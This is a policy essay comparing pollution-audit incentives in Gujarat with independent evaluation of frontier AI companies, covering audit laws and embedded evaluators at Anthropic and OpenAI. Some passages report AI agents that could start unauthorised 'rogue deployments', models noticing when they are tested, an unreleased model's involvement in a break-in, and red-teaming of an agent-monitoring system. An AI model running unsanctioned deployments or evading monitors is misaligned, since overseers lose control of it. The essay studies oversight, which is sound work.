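An AI company could rotate evaluators between models or product lines, and they would keep their access and their knowledge of the company, as audit partners do when a colleague from the same firm takes over. But an expert in biological weapons can't simply swap jobs with an expert in computer intrusion. A company with only two biologists who can do the work might have to alternate between them, and each would know that the other would soon review their judgements.

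Models also change so quickly that an incoming team may never repeat the old tests. The Argentine officers had a reason to be candid because the next officer inherited the same firm and loan. If a new AI team tests only the new model, it is unlikely to discover that the previous team did too little elicitation on the old one. The company could preserve a copy of each model and have the incoming team repeat some of its predecessor's final tests before seeing the original results. Both teams would then have to explain any large difference.

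Replacing the outside evaluator would remove its hope of a renewed contract with that company, but METR's worry about putting off other AI companies would remain, since they read the same reports. A developer that chooses each successor could also still pick a lenient one. If four qualified evaluators rotated among four companies every year, each would return to its first client in the fifth year, after inspecting and inheriting the work of all its competitors. The evaluators could become cautious about criticising one another.

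Outside evaluators also learn from repetition. METR corrected the count of answers in Anthropic's staff survey during its second review of the survey. It needed Anthropic's help to do so, but a new reviewer would first have had to work out how the survey was done. A compromise would be to keep the same organisation but change the person who leads the review, or to replace half the team at a time.

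Where experts are scarce, adding a second reader is probably more practical than replacing all the evaluators. The original evaluators stay, but they know that someone else may repeat part of their work. If being caught hiding a problem would hurt them four times as much as reporting it, and the second reader detects 80% of hidden problems, the company would need to check about 31% of evaluations to make reporting the better choice. If being caught would hurt only twice as much, the company would need to check about 63%.

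These percentages apply to deliberate concealment. Someone who believes a borderline result is noise won't expect a second reader to object, so the prospect of a second reading won't deter them. The second reader can still catch the mistake if they get the raw results and not just the first reader's summary. The company could also reduce what the evaluator stands to lose by reporting, and would then need to check less.

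## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Economists tested four changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether accurate auditors earned more, and they had a second person repeat part of the auditor's work. The experiment is probably the best evidence on whether outside auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer hire them. Illinois, California and the European Union have since made rules for outside checks on AI companies, and all three let the company choose who does the checking.

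### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and send a report to the factory and the regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable, despite apparently strict safeguards. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors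 were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A control group of 240 kept the usual arrangement. The other 233 got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
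2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which means they measured the same pollutants again at the same places. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges never audited this category of factory themselves, so they had no clients to please.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

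Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of control factories without telling the auditors in advance.

### False reports and real pollution

Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A reading in that range is low enough to comply but not so low that it looks suspicious.

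Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings in the control group were within the limit, but auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new arrangement cut this excess by about 80%, to roughly 5 points.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors reported. In the control group, 44% of back-check readings broke the limit, but only about 15.5% of the auditors' readings did, so auditors reported at most 35% of violations. Under the new arrangement, the share was at most 86%. If AI evaluators improved by that much, and a new model had a 20% chance of a serious problem, the risk remaining after a clean report would fall from about 14% to about 3%.

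Many auditors worked under both arrangements at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and they reported more pollution at factories where they had the new terms. This makes it unlikely that the new arrangement simply attracted more honest auditors. But some cheating continued. Under the new terms, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

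The treatment factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty control factories account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine, since the same factories had broken the rules before.

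The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Honest audits probably reduced pollution there because the regulator was more likely to respond severely to extreme readings. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were severe, such as threatening to close the factory or cutting off its electricity. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% were.

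### Which change did the work

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't establish how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can take the extra money without auditing more accurately. If auditors are checked but still depend on factories for work, they gain from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason not to measure.

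There is some evidence on two of the four. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but the control group had none. They also found tentative signs that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at control factories, where nobody had told them to expect back-checks.

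Nobody has comparable evidence from Gujarat on random assignment alone, so a government that adopted only random assignment might get much less than the 80% reduction in false reports.

Two years of data are also not enough to show whether the improvement lasted. Auditors may behave well while a scheme is new, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The improvement cost about $1,300 per factory, against benefits of about $7,300, although the researchers called these estimates far from definitive.

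### The AI audit rules

| Measure | Who must have an outside check | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | 233 factories | Researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | Ran in 2009 and 2010 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models with yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer | The developer | No routine repeat of the work | Law; audits start in 2028 |
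| California SB 813 | Nobody | A company that wants an audit | The company may pay | The state can withdraw its approval of an auditor | Law; the state has until 2028 to set criteria |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign its safety chapter, with exceptions | The developer | Normally the developer | The European Commission can run its own tests | In use; signing is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Large developers, with stricter checks for very large ones | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department can revoke a licence | Bill, since revised |

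Illinois was the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

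That rule prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%, the report would cost the auditor an expected $1 million next year, even though this year's fee is safe.

The Illinois audit also has a narrower purpose than the one in Gujarat. The auditor has to judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or repeat any of the tests on a model, so a developer that sets itself easy rules can pass by following them. The developer then removes material such as trade secrets from the report, publishes it and sends it to the state.

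Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could cut off a factory's electricity.

Illinois already has part of what a central pool would need. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* mentions an amendment that makes large developers pay proportional fees to help cover the cost of administering the law. With a further amendment, the state could also use these fees to hire auditors.

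California's law, which the governor approved on 9 September, does not require any company to have an audit. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 what qualifies an auditor to become an "independent verification organization", the usual American term for an approved AI auditor. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending organisations whose audit reports contain misrepresentations or whose conflicts of interest impair their independence. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

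In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, but also to shop for a lenient auditor, as issuers shop for credit ratings.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which is the nearest thing to a back-check in any of these measures. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been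 able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for such models.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, that organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which is much more useful to know than whether the developer had followed its framework. The organisation would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

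The bill also has a rough equivalent of paying for accuracy. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This would make leniency risky only when problems come to light, so a verifier that passed a dangerous model might keep its licence if the model happened to cause no harm.

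Competition among auditors helps when buyers want quality, but a company that has to buy an audit may just want to pass. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praised the bill for building "a competitive marketplace" of verifiers, but that market could have the same problem.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the new version was still only a proposal on 4 December and would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on third-party audits of these developers.

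### Paying auditors from a common fund

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to the Gujarat design. AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, with larger fees for more complicated work. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

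Evaluators would bid by submitting an assessment plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating assessments, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

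Kalkar and colleagues model the fee on the "accounting support fee" that American public companies and brokers must by law pay to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees public companies' auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board's budget. This is a good precedent for collecting the money and for checking auditors' work. But the fee funds the board, not the audits, and each company still hires its own auditor. The audited party did so in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of.

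The fees drug companies pay to the FDA are limited as a model in the same way, because they help fund the regulator's review and not the trials.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a better precedent for taking the choice of auditor away from the lab. It can order a financial firm to undergo an expert review, and it sometimes appoints the reviewer itself while the firm pays. Another of the proposal's models, the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, shows the risk of relying on voluntary funding. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years, and the board depends on the company to add more.

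The proposal differs from the Gujarat experiment in two ways that matter. An administrator who compares bids can select for skill, but also has more discretion than a lottery allows, and evaluators may learn which kinds of plan win. And nobody's pay would depend directly on accuracy, although reviews of an evaluator's past work would affect its chances of getting more. A lottery among all the evaluators whose bids passed the technical test would keep much of the benefit of both designs. (Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations in AI evaluation, which might gain from a compulsory fund.)

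### Why credit agencies still get chosen by issuers

The United States came close to assigning credit raters after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, under which a board would have chosen the agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study and required the SEC to create an assignment system afterwards unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better.

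The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012, and the commission held a public discussion the following May, but it never adopted an assignment system. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. They also feared that investors would treat a rating from a government-assigned agency as government-approved, at a time when Congress wanted investors to rely less on ratings. The SEC also had the less disruptive option of making issuers share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish their own ratings.

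The Gujarat results appeared in 2013, too late for the study to consider. They weaken the first objection, because assigned auditors did better work when someone checked it and accuracy affected their pay. The second objection also applies to AI, because a customer could easily mistake "the government chose this evaluator" for "the government says this model is safe". California's law already requires the state to declare that its criteria aren't an endorsement.

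Congress had also allowed the SEC to decide against assignment. A legislature that wants AI auditors to be assigned would do better to require this by law than to ask a regulator to consider it.

### Too few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. By contrast, few organisations can test the most powerful AI models. Many of their staff share professional and social circles with the people they evaluate, as Kalkar and colleagues note, and assigning evaluators by lottery would not change that.

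Choosing the evaluator by lottery can still help in a small field. Suppose there are three evaluators, who find 90%, 70% and 50% of serious problems. A company that wants good news and knows their records will hire the third. An evaluator chosen by lottery would find 70% on average, or 80% if the third were excluded. If only one organisation can do a particular test, a lottery is useless, but a central pool can still pay that organisation and somebody else can check its results.

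Back-checks also deter less when there are few audits. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a Gujarat auditor who falsified ten visits would have had an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor who writes one report a year would have only a 20% chance. Evidence from the Argentine loan officers suggests that the chance of exposure may need to be between 25% and 50% before honesty is the better strategy. With so few audits, it would therefore make sense to back-check part of every one.

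Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. This would suit AI better than drawing auditors every year.

### Secrecy, cost and politics

AI companies reasonably worry about showing their secrets to an evaluator they didn't choose, especially one that also works for competitors. A back-check adds a second group of outsiders. Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors copy and require them to work on the premises, and the same rules could cover assigned auditors and back-checkers.

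A company can also abuse secrecy by withholding whatever would look bad. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access and evaluators to be able to report publicly that the evidence was insufficient. The second idea is easy to implement and probably more important, because a company that hides a document would then risk losing its clean report.

Keeping audit reports from the public does less damage than keeping them from the regulator. In Gujarat the reports went to the factory and the regulator, and pollution still fell. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), but the Commerce Department would read them. The department's access to the reports matters more than a public summary if the department is willing to act on them.

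Cost is a weaker objection. If an audit cost $5 million and repeating a fifth of it cost another $1 million, a company at Illinois's revenue threshold would pay 1.2% of its yearly revenue, and the leading developers would pay a far smaller share. Delay could be a bigger problem. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so a six-week audit before each release would take up most of that time. A yearly audit would avoid the delay but would have to cover about six releases.

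Whoever assigns the evaluators may also have interests of their own. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the commerce secretary would license verifiers and revoke their licences. An administration close to one developer could refuse to license a strict evaluator, or remove one that had embarrassed that developer. Critics have also doubted that the act does enough to establish the office that would implement it, as the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* suggests.

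A public lottery would reduce the risk of political interference because officials can't steer a random draw, though they could still decide which names go into it. Kalkar and colleagues would give licensing, assignment and payment to separately governed bodies, possibly outside government. California's law and the FRONTIER Act already let officials decide who qualifies as an auditor, so both carry much of the risk of political interference even though the company still makes the final choice.

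### Measuring smoke and judging a model

The most serious difference between the two settings is that a pollution measurement has a correct value. An auditor and a back-checker can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit. The readings won't match exactly, because a factory's smoke varies from day to day, but if one auditor's readings are usually lower than the back-checks, the auditor is probably cheating or careless.

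Two honest evaluators of an AI model can disagree for many reasons. One may be better at elicitation, or may read an ambiguous answer more strictly. If they earned a bonus for agreeing, they would also have a reason to report what they expected the other to say. They would earn the bonus even if both missed a danger, and an evaluator who reported an unusual but correct worry would lose it.

Planting flaws would make it possible to pay evaluators for correct answers, with a reward for each flaw found and a deduction for each false alarm. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar approach for certifying evaluators, with simulated cases mixed into routine work so that nobody knows which ones are tests. However, evaluators might become good at finding only the kind of flaw that people plant.

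A second team can also back-check much of an AI evaluation. It can rerun a sample of the tests, count the hours the first team spent on elicitation, and look for results left out of the report. It can't check an overall judgement that the risk is "very low" in the same way. With the original answers to Anthropic's staff survey, a back-checker could have found the missing answer in an afternoon, but would still have had to form an opinion on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher.

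## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Repeating part of an AI evaluation requires the original answers, the logs and often a model that the public can't use, and companies rarely let these leave their own systems. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to host embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation but have almost as much access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. These evaluators could have an insider's knowledge and still be independent. But no law required the arrangement, so the companies set most of the terms.

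### The first pilots

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) counts an exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first of its kind. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that a skilled outsider can find weaknesses that insiders miss, but it reveals little about the parts of the system that the employee had no time to attack.

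In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make these deployments very hard to stop.

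The companies had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for permission. However, any company could leave the project silently before it had approved the release of its own information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results were bad, the published report would look exactly the same. (Nothing suggests that one did.)

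METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It had a "relatively high bar" for disputing redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal caution, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been as strict with equally weak claims that flattered a company.

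### The September pledges

Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. A model can do serious harm within a company before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and some models notice when someone is testing them.

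In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check that a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, in which Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

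Both companies also promised to let evaluators decide what to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

This was a large change from the usual terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. Its sample contract treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of its staff survey as late as May 2026.

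Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring an evaluator who never sees an internal document.

### Negotiations over publication

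Anthropic and OpenAI promised independence in public but privately asked for significant control over publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

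Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. Newer firms need its approval before they publish, at least until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts. Practice evidently varied. According to one contract Reuters saw, the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent.

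The companies mainly worried that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to worry about leaks. Both are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and an outside evaluator can leak information by accident. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

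But a company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence about danger. A new training method that makes models improve much faster, for example, would interest both competitors and anyone trying to estimate how soon the company's models will cross a capability threshold.

The proposed precautions would also make evaluation worse. Employees will probably be less candid if a colleague is sitting beside the evaluator. Evaluators who can work at only one company at a time have fewer alternatives if that company asks them to leave, so they depend on it more. They also lose the chance to compare companies' practices.

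### What the companies agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can require redactions, but it can't veto METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

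Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has developed a test of models' virology skills, and with the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo has a team of six there for four months, and Transluce planned to send staff for six weeks from early December.

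| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, although Anthropic can refuse requests | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not because it is unfavourable |
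| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | METR publishes after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and no results on internal-only models may appear |

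The host company chose the evaluator in every case. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic.

Payment varies more. METR took no fee from Anthropic for its first embedded assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both get free use of the companies' models or computing power. Anthropic pays Accenture, but when it announced the arrangement it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, and some declined.

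Accenture's arrangement may be the least independent, because the firm is new to the work and Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms presumably applies to it. A credit rating agency depends on an issuer for its fee, but it doesn't need the issuer's approval to publish a rating. Anthropic's right of approval is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish "without editorial control", even if Anthropic intends the right to be temporary.

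Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

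The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce finds that such a model behaves worse than the released ones, the board committee will learn about it but the public won't.

### Short of employee-like access

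Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Several researchers made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes are narrow, only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

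Under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list can still contact the evaluators, but they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This defeats much of the purpose of allowing contact, because employees are much less likely to share a minor doubt if the company will hear about it first. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", and METR learned about earlier misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents from this kind of conversation.

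Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

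Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible organisations, but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. The programme may well fulfil the accord, which asked for less.

Both judgements are fair. OpenAI has moved from approving assessors' publications to asking for redactions, and evaluators can now examine training runs as well as finished models. But if an unexpected clue leads to another team's files, these evaluators need permission to read them, while an employee in a comparable job could read them without asking.

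### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's first large assessment with embedded access, published on 5 November, asked how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

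Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported, more simply, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative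 assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR then guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that AI let the team try many more ideas, because each had previously taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also don't directly measure AI's share of the acceleration,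 because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

Anthropic's risk assessment depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so the 80% matters. If the total pace is *g* times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (*g* − 1).

At METR's central estimate of 2, this comes to 1.8, just below a doubling. It reaches 2 when *g* is 2.25, well within METR's range. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's threshold uses an earlier comparison period. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but said those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have already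 been crossed, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

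The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, and there is no sign that Anthropic meant to deceive. But it put the estimate on the reassuring side of a threshold without saying how close it was. Readers of the public version could not have noticed this. METR noticed because Anthropic let it read both versions, and this may be the clearest example so far of what embedded access can add.

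### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

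METR included a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see that METR had key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but they can't see what these showed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Readers can still check part of the argument by disputing the choice of benchmark index, using other assumptions and comparing Anthropic with other developers. They can also see how much of it depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Adding internal models' scores, which outsiders cannot reproduce, makes a lasting acceleration more likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

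Readers can't check how METR got from this evidence to its overall judgement. The benchmark estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so METR's central figure of 2 depends partly on evidence that readers can't weigh. No outside critic would notice if METR misread an internal forecast.

As an invented example, suppose evaluators reach the wrong conclusion in 20% of assessments, and critics who can read all the evidence catch half of those mistakes. Publishing the evidence would cut the share of assessments with uncorrected mistakes to 10%. If the company redacts the evidence, the share stays at 20%, even if the evaluator is honest and no one altered the conclusion.

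Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to Brinsa. The second reason is also a safety argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

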